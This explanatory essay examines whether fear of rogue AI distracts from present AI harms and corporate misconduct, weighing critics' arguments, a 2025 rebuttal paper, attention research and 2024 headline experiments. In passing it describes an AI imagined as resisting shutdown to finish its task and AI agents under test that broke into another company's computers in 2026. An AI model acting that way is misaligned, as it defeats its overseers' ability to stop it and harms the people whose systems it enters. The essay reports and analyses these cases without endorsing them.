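# Does concern about rogue AI distract from misconduct inside technology companies?

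## The claim and the terms it uses

The distraction claim is that concern about rogue AI (AI systems that escape their makers' control) makes people pay less attention to the damage AI does now and to misconduct by the companies behind it. Researchers, journalists and campaigners have made this claim in various forms since at least 2016. It became common in public debate in 2023, when the heads of several leading AI companies signed a warning about human extinction. The argument changed in 2026, when AI agents broke into other companies' computers.

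People who fear rogue AI have in mind events such as a system finding a way to keep running when engineers try to switch it off, because it cannot finish its task once it is off. Their critics would rather talk about cases such as the police arresting a man because a program matched his face to the wrong photograph. The distraction claim is that legislators, reporters and voters spend some time on the first kind of case that they would otherwise have spent on the second.

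The claim that concern about rogue AI distracts from misconduct inside technology companies is about cause and effect. It does not depend on whether rogue AI is possible, because whether a fear is well founded does not determine whether it distracts from other problems. Many people who make the claim also think the fear is groundless, and they tend to argue the two points together, so a reader has to separate them.

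### What the words mean

Rogue AI is an AI system that acts against its makers' intentions and beyond their control. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds that writers on both sides of the debate use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. The paper proposes using "existential risk" to mean only human extinction, since most of the debate is about that.

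They also separate two ways in which AI might cause extinction. People could cause the disaster by accident or malice, for instance by using AI to design a pathogen, or an AI system could pursue goals that clash with human interests, which some writers call "going rogue". The terms "existential risk" and "rogue AI" therefore overlap but don't mean the same thing. A terrorist with a perfectly obedient AI system could pose an existential risk without any rogue AI, while a program that breaks into one company's servers against its makers' wishes fits the definition of rogue AI but doesn't threaten extinction. Such a program would probably be an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line.

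The other side of the claim concerns present harms and corporate misconduct, which critics also often conflate. Present harms are the damage AI systems already do, such as biased decisions, fraud, sexual deepfakes and harm to young users. Corporate misconduct covers unlawful, negligent or deceptive acts by a company or its staff, including concealment and retaliation against critics.

AI error and human misconduct can each occur without the other. In 2015, researchers described a machine-learning tool for predicting which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in most situations, but it wrongly recommended that doctors send asthma patients home. The tool had learned from hospital records, in which asthma patients rarely appeared as needing further care because the hospital had always sent them straight to intensive care. Such an error could kill a patient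 even if nobody had lied or broken a rule.

Swoboda and colleagues cite a *Washington Post* report from July 2024 about a complaint that whistleblowers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The whistleblowers alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. If true, this is misconduct, even if it hurt no users. Because misconduct and harm to users are different, they also require different evidence. A survey that finds the public still worried about biased software is not evidence that anyone is finding out what companies conceal.

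Framing means selecting and wording the facts of a story so that one cause, culprit or remedy stands out. The headlines "AI wipes customer's records" and "Company gave untested program the power to delete records" could describe the same event. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes a real case in which OpenAI published an alarming story about its model GPT-4 and left out the prompts and interventions of the humans involved. The historian Yuval Noah Harari then retold the story in nearly the same form. Anthropomorphic language, which gives a machine human traits such as wanting, deciding or escaping, is a common framing technique.

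### From a blind spot to a manoeuvre, 2016 to 2023

In October 2016 Crawford and Calo, two scholars who had helped to organise a series of White House workshops on AI, published *There is a blind spot in AI research* in *Nature*. They wrote that doctors, employers, lenders and courts were already using AI systems, but that there were no agreed methods for assessing how such systems affect people over time. One of their examples was software that judges used to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that it mistakenly flagged black defendants as likely to reoffend at almost twice the rate for white defendants.

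Crawford and Calo complained that hypothetical situations had dominated the public debate. They meant both the superintelligent machine that rules or destroys humanity and the trolley problem, a puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one, which commentators had revived for driverless cars.

Crawford and Calo's claim was milder than the ones that followed. They thought researchers were distracted, and they wanted funding for what they called social-systems analysis, the study of how an AI system affects everyone it touches, from conception to regulation. They did not accuse any company of stirring up the fear. They discussed the fear and the neglect together but offered no evidence that the fear had caused the neglect.

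The argument revived after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter that asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and three co-authors replied within days in a statement published by her research institute, DAIR (2023). According to TIME, Gebru had lost her job as co-lead of Google's ethical-AI team in 2020 after she refused to take her name off a paper about the biases of large language models (she says Google fired her, but Google says she resigned).

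She and her co-authors on that paper accused the letter's signatories of ignoring worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also argued that describing a machine as if it were a person credits it with agency it does not have: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people initially signed it. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's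 leadership had signed.

The chief executives' signatures drew the most suspicion, because it seemed odd for a company head to warn that his own product might end the human race. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay published the day after the statement, proposed a test of sincerity. It argued that industry leaders who believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments.

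*Nature*'s editors joined in that June with an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, reproduced in part. They argued that talk of an all-powerful machine makes nations race to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry, presumably because a government that fears falling behind does not want to slow its own firms. They also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists run the discussion and leaves other communities out.

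The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, one of Gebru's co-authors, went furthest. In August they published the essay that became Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, housing discrimination, and wage theft by management software. They accused corporate laboratories of using pseudoscientific reports to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Their examples included OpenAI's technical reports on GPT-4. Outsiders could not test the claims in those reports because OpenAI would not describe the training data.

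They compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that produce random answers. That part of their case has aged badly, because it is hard to reconcile with agents that can break into a company's systems. But the list of harms and the complaint about secrecy do not depend on the comparison.

The claim changed in two ways between 2016 and 2023. The people said to be distracted were now the public and its regulators rather than the research community. Crawford and Calo had presented the distraction as a blind spot, but Hanna and Bender presented it as a tactic.

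The signatories had an answer to the charge of distraction from the first day. The Center for AI Safety's staff wrote that it was crucial to address the harm people were already suffering. PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reports that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said it would be reckless to ignore present harms and equally reckless to attend to nothing else. Such statements are easy to make and don't show where attention went afterwards, but they do make it unfair to accuse the organisers of asking people to ignore present harms.

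### What changed in 2026

For ten years both sides argued about a threat that had not materialised. Both sides have had a real incident to argue about since July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, apply the distraction claim to the break-in. They argue that talk of "rogue" and "agentic" AI made OpenAI's security failures seem like unpredictable quirks of a machine, when people should have examined them as ordinary questions of corporate responsibility, cybersecurity and product safety. The supposed rogue AI and the supposed misconduct are now the same incident, so the dispute is over how to describe it, and no longer over whether a remote danger draws attention from a near one. The break-in also makes it harder to dismiss loss of control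 as purely imaginary, though an intrusion at one company is far from extinction.

The older version of the claim is still current. Bender told the BBC in 2026 that the companies are saying "look over here" while environmental destruction and labour exploitation go on. The Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) repeats her words. Amodei, a chief executive, has candidly conceded a different charge, but this does not answer Bender's. In remarks that Willison (2026) reproduced in August, he said that by far the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that they have not yet delivered on their promises to benefit the world, and he urged critics to press that point instead of complaining about messaging and marketing.

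### Who holds which view

The dispute does not divide neatly between industry and its critics, although Gebru, Hanna and Bender do regard rogue AI as largely a fantasy and corporate power as the real problem. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, complained to Fast Company in 2023 that Hinton, who had just left Google to warn about AI, had not really supported Gebru and others when they took real risks to challenge the dangerous impulses of corporations.

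But some executives dismiss the extinction debate too. *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction 'absurd'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI developer Cohere, called those debates an absurd use of the public's attention. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserve our full attention. If alarm were simply good advertising for AI, both men would have had good reason to join in. A critic can reply that alarm helps some firms and hurts others. Luccioni and LaCroix point out that fear of catastrophe helps to justify strict licensing and costly compliance rules, which may favour the established laboratories over smaller rivals.

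The people who take the extinction risk seriously include scientists such as Hinton and Bengio, and the company heads who warn of the danger while building the systems. The critics doubt mainly the motives of the company heads.

Many people worry about both present harms and extinction. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), Brauner and Chan, two doctoral researchers in AI, wrote that the danger of extinction is no reason to stop talking about present harms, and that addressing current problems could help prevent later ones. In *Why Worry?* (2023), the editors of the magazine *Asterisk* denied outright that their concern was a distraction and listed privacy, inequality and jobs among their worries, along with the end of life on earth.

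The philosopher Huw Price gave this camp its most careful defence. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), his reply to *Nature*'s editors, he argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. For a technology that might threaten the human species, he suggested commercial aviation's record of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on the risk. This is a good argument for taking the risk seriously, but it doesn't refute the distraction claim, since a risk can deserve all the attention it gets and still draw that attention from somewhere else. Price replies that regulators have to deal with both kinds of risk anyway, and that a coordinated approach wastes less of their limited time and money.

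### Five routes

How would the distraction come about? There are at least five ways, and each would leave different traces.

1. People who hear about extinction come to worry less about biased decisions, fraud or deepfakes.
2. Editors and reporters give speculative catastrophes the space they would otherwise have given to documented harm.
3. When an AI system does damage, people blame the machine and so blame the company less.
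4. Journalists, regulators and employees who are watching for dangerous machines fail to notice or expose what managers are doing.
5. Lawmakers spend their limited time on future systems and leave present harms without rules or enforcement.

Critics seldom say which of these they mean, though some are specific. Sarah Myers West, the managing director of the AI Now Institute, meant the fifth when she said that the March 2023 letter's focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now" (AI Now Institute, *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause on training*). Gebru's remark about artifacts and builders and the complaint about Hugging Face both belong to the third.

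Distraction by one route does not imply distraction by another. A newspaper may fill its front page with AI doomsday stories while its readers go on worrying about their jobs, and voters may care about deepfakes while their legislature does nothing about them. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested what they call the "distraction hypothesis" by measuring what members of the public think after reading headlines, which covers only the first route. On the fourth route, concern about rogue AI might even help expose misconduct, since an employee whose job is to worry about rogue AI is well placed to see when a company cuts corners on safety, and may report it.

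## The distraction argument, premise by premise

People who call the fear of rogue AI a distraction have mostly done so in interviews, opinion pieces and blog posts, where nobody has to set out the steps. Swoboda and colleagues collected statements of this kind and turned them into an argument with numbered premises. They did so in order to criticise it, and they don't claim that any one critic holds the whole of it. Their first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

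1. Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
2. Technology executives dominate the public debate on AI policy and use their position to argue for self-regulation.
3. AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. Political leaders aim their legislative proposals at what AI may do in the future.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harm AI causes today. The conclusion is that it does distract.

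The conclusion follows from the two premises, so the dispute is about whether they are true. As Swoboda and colleagues word it, the first premise requires all four effects, but a critic needs fewer. If talk of extinction misdirected legislators but had no effect on investment, it would still be a distraction, so a full rebuttal has to address each effect. The list also omits blame and concealment, so refuting the argument would not answer those complaints.

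### The four effects

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms.

The investment exists. They quote the 2024 AI Index, Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, which found that funding for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) had grown nearly eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they see no evidence that fear of extinction brought the money in. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investors, and the rush that followed made people worry about where AI was heading. The dates fit, since ChatGPT came out months before the open letter and the extinction statement of 2023.

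Still, the warnings could have attracted more investment afterwards. Luccioni and LaCroix think they did, because saying that a product could destroy civilisation implies that it is powerful, and so raises its market value. That is a guess about how investors think. Even if it is right, extra investment is not in itself a distraction. It could pay for work on both present and future risks, as Swoboda and colleagues point out. It could also put more half-tested products on the market, which would be a serious complaint but a separate one from distraction.

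They respond to the claim that executives dominate the debate by noting that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the extinction statement. They argue that executives are prominent because they already had power and money, and that tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, usually by playing down risks.

The point about power is sound but limited. The head of a large AI company could probably get a meeting with a minister whatever he wanted to discuss, but critics object to his choice of subject, and his power doesn't explain why he would choose extinction. A list of signatures is also a poor measure of influence, because a professor and a chief executive count once each. The tobacco comparison doesn't help much either, because if executives normally play down the dangers of their products, it needs explaining why some play them up. Swoboda and colleagues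 grant that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from present harms, but they regard this as ordinary business behaviour that talk of existential risk did not cause.

Their answer on the third effect, companies steering discussion towards the future, is the weakest. They point out that in February 2024 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and that the company took the feature offline. They also take the OpenAI whistleblowers' complaint about restrictive agreements to suggest that the company wanted less discussion of every kind of harm. But Pichai was responding to a public embarrassment, so this is weak evidence of which subjects Google raises when it has a choice. The OpenAI example may even favour the critics, because a company that talks freely about the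 far future while its contracts keep employees quiet about current safety practices is doing roughly what the critics allege.

Swoboda and colleagues concede that such steering could cause some distraction if companies talked only about systems that don't exist yet and openly played down current harms. They doubt a company would try it, because frightened voters and politicians are likely to demand more regulation now. This argument is better than either example, but it applies only to deliberate steering.

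They cite what politicians did as evidence against the fourth effect. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar matters but vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement. These examples refute the claim that politicians who hear about extinction stop acting on anything else, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that politicians would otherwise have done more about other problems. California's legislators spent time on the vetoed bill, and nobody knows what they would have done with that time instead.

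The British government's AI Safety Summit of 2023 is an awkward case for Swoboda and colleagues, who agree that it emphasised existential risk. They reply that international meetings naturally take up global problems, much as climate summits give more time to warming than to air pollution. That is a reasonable excuse for one summit, but it would be less reasonable if the government had then neglected problems at home. Evidence of such neglect would be found in its legislation rather than in the summit's agenda.

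The linking premise is weaker than the first. Swoboda and colleagues object that attention and resources are not always zero-sum, meaning that one issue can sometimes gain them without another losing them, so all four effects could occur without any distraction. This is logically correct, but a critic can still make the weaker claim that the effects usually distract, or distract somewhat. Swoboda and colleagues allow for this, since they accept that there could be "some" distraction "in principle and in practice".

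Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported" and lacks empirical support. That is a fair criticism of people who assert the claim as fact, because causal claims need evidence. But a reader could easily take "unsupported" to mean "false". Failing to find evidence counts against a claim only when somebody has looked where the evidence would probably have turned up, and Swoboda and colleagues cite no study that examined whether warnings of extinction raised investment.

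One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter and campaigns on extreme risks from AI. The other six list only academic institutions, and Swoboda and colleagues published the paper in the academic journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in November 2025. The institute has an obvious interest in the conclusion that its message does no damage, which is a reason to check the steps of the argument. They are mostly reasonable, but the examples of corporate behaviour don't give the conclusion enough support.

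### What would have happened otherwise

The distraction claim compares the attention that present harms get with the attention they would have got if people had talked less about catastrophe. Every version of the claim depends on this counterfactual, which nobody can observe.

Suppose a newspaper runs 20 stories about AI each month, 15 on present harms and 5 on catastrophe. A year later, after much talk of extinction, it runs 60 a month, 30 on each. The share of stories on present harms has fallen from 75% to 50%, but their number has doubled.

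A critic can cite the share of stories about present harms and a sceptic their number, both accurately. The figures support the claim that present harms have become a smaller part of the conversation, but they also show that the paper covers them no less than it used to. The distraction argument depends on whether the paper covers them less than it would have done otherwise, which the figures can't establish. The following three possibilities are all consistent with the same 60 stories.

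| What the paper would have run without the surge in talk of catastrophe | Stories on present harms in that case | Stories on present harms it actually ran | Effect of the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 AI stories, in the old proportions | 45 | 30 | 15 fewer |
| 35 AI stories, with 5 on catastrophe | 30 | 30 | None |
| 20 AI stories, as a year earlier | 15 | 30 | 15 more |

The first row would be right if a popular new product had made the editors want 60 AI stories a month with or without the alarm about extinction, so that each extra story about extinction replaced a story about something else. The last row would be right if the alarm had made AI a major subject, and the editors had then sent reporters to investigate biased software as well. Choosing between the rows requires information about how the editors decide, which counting more stories can't provide.

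The share of stories about present harms can matter even when their number rises, because readers have limited time. Someone who read eight of the paper's AI stories a month, picked at random, would on average have read six a month about present harms in the first year and four in the second. The same goes for anything else of fixed size, such as a front page or a two-hour committee hearing. So the falling share is some evidence of distraction among readers, if they don't read more about AI when more is published and don't skip the stories about catastrophes.

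Some critics make only the complaint about proportion. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), for example, AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but objects that superintelligence gets "outsized attention" when highly capable models already need urgent governance. Whether the attention is outsized depends on how much the subject deserves, and people who disagree about the probability of catastrophe will disagree about that too, even if they agree on every figure in the newspaper example.

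Swoboda and colleagues' positive evidence has the same limitation as the newspaper's figures. They report that interest in AI ethics, judging by Google searches, grew or held steady while talk of existential risk spread, and that organisations working on present harms kept receiving money. Neither interest nor funding collapsed, but ChatGPT made people curious about everything to do with AI, and searches about ethics might have grown faster or more slowly if nobody had mentioned extinction.

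A researcher can get closer to the counterfactual by comparing groups that differ only in what they hear, as Hoes and Gilardi did by randomly assigning headlines to survey respondents. Researchers can't randomly assign extinction warnings to parliaments, so for legislation and news, the best they can do is probably to compare similar places, or the months before and after a sudden event, and to ask the people involved why they made their choices.

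### On purpose or by accident

The critics also disagree, often within a single article, about whether anyone intends to distract. A charge of deliberate diversion needs evidence of intent, such as an internal memo, a lobbyist's instructions, testimony from a witness, or at least a pattern of raising extinction whenever a bill on present harms comes up for a vote. It also needs evidence that the diversion worked, because an attempt can fail. A charge of unintended distraction needs only evidence of the effect. Proof that an executive was sincere would therefore rebut the charge of deliberate diversion, but his warnings could still distract people.

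Luccioni and LaCroix make both charges, but against different people. They describe the alarm about AI as a moral panic, a sociological term for public outrage out of proportion to the threat. Authorities and newspapers usually start such panics by stirring up fear of a marginal group, but here, they argue, the heads and investors of the leading laboratories have "actively cultivated and weaponised" a fear of their own products. They say protesters then add to the panic unintentionally, because campaigning against "AI" as if it were a single independent being means accepting the industry's picture of it. The claim about protesters is at least psychologically plausible. For the claim about laboratory heads and investors, they point mainly to who issues the warnings and who profits from them, but people can profit from a belief they adopted for other reasons.

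*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) avoids this difficulty by focusing on conflicts of interest. It uses a standard definition, under which a person has a conflict of interest when a secondary interest tends to bias his judgement about a primary one. AI companies profit from AI, so anyone who relies on them for ethical guidance has reason to be careful. Jecker and colleagues add that conflicts that don't involve money can work subconsciously. An executive may therefore sincerely believe his warning, and leave no memo suggesting otherwise, but still find it easier to believe in a danger that his own engineers are best placed to prevent than in one that would oblige him to withdraw a product.

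They also assert that existential risk grabs headlines and so diverts attention from immediate threats, but they give less evidence for this. To show that present harms trouble many people, they cite a 2023 *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists, in which 58% said that AI tools can entrench bias and 55% that they make fraud easier. But the extinction statement also came out in 2023, so if anything the poll suggests that the scientists had not been distracted. The poll was about AI in scientific research, though, so it is probably weak evidence about the public.

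The philosopher David Thorstad of Vanderbilt University has made the charge in both forms. In a 2024 blog post, which Swoboda and colleagues summarise, he argued that companies talk about existential risk to appear safety-minded, and that politicians do so to divert attention from their failures on present problems. The version he gave on the podcast Into AI Safety, in an interview recorded in October 2025, doesn't require anybody to be cynical. He said that people worried about extinction have captured the term "AI safety", which ought to cover such things as military uses of AI and the theft of information by foreign governments. Researchers and donors have focused the term on extinction, he said, which makes it "harder to get money and attention for the other risks". A donor who gives to "AI safety" may think the money goes towards all of these risks.

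This is easier to check than a claim about motives, because grants are recorded. Thorstad also disclosed his own funding. Effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good with its money and treats AI as a leading danger, paid for most of an earlier research post of his, and he had a grant from a fund with Silicon Valley money when he spoke. He was arguing against the priorities of people who had paid him, while funding usually biases people toward their funders' views.

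Meghan Houser's 2026 essay in The Contrarian is the sharpest recent statement of the distraction argument. She borrows the term "accountability sink" from the writer Dan Davies and uses it for something that lets people pass responsibility along until no one holds it. For example, a clerk says that the computer won't allow a refund. The customer can't argue with the computer, and the clerk didn't write the rule. Houser calls superintelligent AI the ultimate accountability sink because discussion of what the technology might decide to do displaces discussion of what its makers are choosing to do with it.

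Houser argues that a company can shift blame onto a machine that doesn't exist yet, mainly by hinting that it already does. In her view, OpenAI did this after its agents broke into Hugging Face, by presenting the event as a warning to the world about a mysterious creature it had discovered. The public then stopped pressing the question she thinks it should have asked: "why did you aim that thing and turn the safety lock off". She sees the same move when people blame "the algorithm" for radicalisation online, or cite China as the reason the United States can't regulate.

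Houser calls OpenAI's account a "sleight of hand", which implies intent, but she also says that the industry contains plenty of true believers. An accountability sink can work without anyone scheming, since the clerk may sincerely regret that the computer won't give the refund. Her version also avoids the objections of Swoboda and colleagues, because it concerns blame, which isn't among their four effects. But she gives no evidence that readers of the "rogue agents" story held OpenAI less responsible than readers of a plainer account would have.

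### The reply that worries reinforce each other

Those who reject the distraction claim often go further and say that concern about catastrophe helps efforts to address present harms. In economists' terms, they treat the two concerns as complements, where more of one brings more of the other, while those who make the claim treat them as substitutes.

This could work in a few ways. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that a disaster as large as extinction prompts people to think about the many paths that might lead to it, some of which involve existing problems. People who distrust AI companies over one danger may also be quicker to believe bad news about another. And Swoboda and colleagues agree with Brauner and Chan that some remedies may address both problems. Jecker and colleagues, who are on the other side of the dispute, give a good example of the overlap. Misinformation is a present harm,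 and conspiracy theories about an infectious disease can help the disease spread and so make a global pandemic more likely.

Even Houser gives the reply some support. She calls it good news that the 2026 alarm has more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation, and she mentions new activity in states and cities. She also wants them to look at labour law and market regulation, but she doesn't suggest they were about to do so before the alarm.

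The reply is strongest when applied to concern, because people can worry more about one problem without worrying less about another. It is weaker for resources that can be spent only once. For example, Swoboda and colleagues note that a person worried about current systems might want developers to clean bias and toxic language out of their training data, while on some views of existential risk that work would achieve nothing. A safety team with one budget has to choose between these priorities. A donor does too, and Thorstad's complaint about donors is hard to dismiss. He says that effective altruists and similar philanthropists have moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, towards AI safety and away from causes such as saving lives at about $5,000 each.

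To check the scale, the podcast's host, Jacob Haimes, estimated total spending on AI safety in 2024 at roughly $180 million. About $136 million of that came from one funder, Open Philanthropy, which gave just over twice as much to global health. Private investment in AI that year was about $150 billion. Haimes's total is well below Thorstad's upper figure, and it doesn't show where the money would otherwise have gone. But if Thorstad is right about where the money came from, the people who lost most from the shift were probably people in poor countries who might otherwise have received malaria nets, rather than victims of biased software.

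## Whether warnings of catastrophe lower concern about present harms

Two theories, one from the psychology of risk and the other from research on how the news shapes public opinion, suggest that people have a limited capacity for concern. Both are older than the argument about AI.

### A limited supply of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. According to *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021), she first used the idea to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. Later research found that the 2008 recession made people more doubtful that climate change was real or severe. If worry about AI works the same way, someone who has just become frightened of extinction should worry less about deepfakes.

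In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, the communication researcher Zhu (1992) argued that public debate as a whole is a zero-sum game. An American network's evening news lasted about 22 minutes without advertisements, enough for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* had room for about eight. Cable channels and specialist magazines were adding space, but Zhu doubted that audiences had the time or mental capacity to use it. Even when people could name as many important issues as they liked, they named no more than four or five on average.

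Zhu put the competition into an equation. With only one rival issue, it says:

change in P = b × M × Q − c × N × P

P is the percentage of the public who call an issue the country's most important problem, and Q is the percentage who name its rival. M and N are the numbers of news stories about the issue and the rival. The researcher estimates b and c from the data, and they describe how strongly news coverage changes people's answers. The first term is the support the issue wins from its rival, and the second is the support it loses to its rival.

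Suppose that 30% of people name the budget deficit as their main concern and 20% name a war, and that one week's news has 10 stories on the deficit and 40 on the war. If each story wins over 0.1% of the people who name the other issue, the deficit gains 0.001 × 10 × 20 = 0.2 percentage points and loses 0.001 × 40 × 30 = 1.2. Its share falls by one point in a week, although the deficit itself hasn't shrunk. According to the distraction claim, stories about extinction reduce concern about biased software in the same way.

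Zhu tested the model on 48 weeks of American news and polling from 1990 and 1991, using the deficit, the Gulf War and the recession. The deficit and the war lost supporters to each other, as he had predicted. But news about either made people more concerned about the recession, probably because reporters speculated about what a war or a deficit would do to the economy. Zhu counted four of the six possible relationships as competitive, though two of the four weren't statistically significant.

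The recession result is encouraging for people who reject the distraction claim, because a story about an AI agent that breaks into a company may well mention fraud or careless security, just as the war stories mentioned the economy. Still, issues usually seem to compete. In *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, Peng and Zhu (2022) analysed Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020 and found that issues mainly competed for the American public's attention, and that the balance between competition and cooperation hadn't changed over that period.

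Both studies rely on polls that ask which problem facing the country is most important, which tilts the result towards finding that problems compete for concern. If each person gives one answer and more people say "the war", fewer can say "the deficit", even if everybody worries about the deficit as much as before.

In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tracked attention and worry separately in the United States, Italy and China during the COVID-19 pandemic. As people paid more attention to the virus and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry less about climate change. Sisco and colleagues conclude that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

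In Britain, too, concern about climate change barely changed early in the pandemic, while attention to it on Twitter fell. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four questions about how serious climate change was, the average answer didn't change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Meanwhile, the share of British tweets that contained the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%.

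A team led by the political scientist Oleg Smirnov, however, found support for Weber's theory on Twitter, according to WRVO's *Study finds COVID-19 distracted people, forcing climate change to the back burner* (2022). Tweets about climate change expressed less fear and anger as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose. But tweets are a poor measure of worry, since a person can stop posting about a danger and still fear it. The result therefore fits a finite pool of attention at least as well as it fits Weber's theory.

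If concern about AI follows the same pattern, warnings of extinction would lead people to think and talk less about biased software, but they would still tell pollsters it worries them.

### The experiments of 2024

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 to test whether headlines warning of extinction reduce concern about present harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice. They preregistered each experiment, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting data.

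The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and the control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in quality of writing.

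Participants then rated various outcomes of AI. In Study 1 they rated AI's capability, meaning how likely it was that AI would or could cause a given problem. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 used all three measures.

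They had registered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, three or four would probably look significant by luck even if the headlines did nothing, so Hoes and Gilardi also report p-values adjusted for the number of tests. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. The effects of the existential headlines were:

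| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in the average rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
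| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. They didn't weaken people's belief that AI was causing or would cause immediate harm, and if anything slightly strengthened it. Participants in Study 3 rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

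The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened. This is roughly what the critics fear, and it is plausible, because a biased hiring program may seem less important to someone who has just read about human extinction. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

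Study 3 didn't repeat the result, and its estimate was slightly positive. It deserves considerable weight because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement, while those in Study 2 rated one statement of each kind. But the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for Study 3 of about −0.18 to +0.40, which excludes a fall as large as 0.42 but allows a smaller one. The plain average of the two studies is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. If that is the true effect, it is too small to matter much, at least after a single reading.

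The adjustment for multiple tests also calls for some caution. It reduces the risk of reporting effects that don't exist, but it makes real effects easier to miss, and that is the greater danger here because this paper's main claim is that there is no effect. Findings that favour the other side need the same caution. AI's perceived capability to cause immediate harm rose by 0.18, which might suggest that one worry increases another, but the rise shrank in Study 3 and was no longer significant after the adjustment.

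The only sign of distraction in the three experiments comes from the impact question, which is the hardest measure to interpret and may not have worked well. Participants rated the impact of existential risks as about equal to that of immediate risks, which is odd because existential risks include extinction. Perhaps they gave high ratings to anything that sounded bad, or didn't take the catastrophic statements literally.

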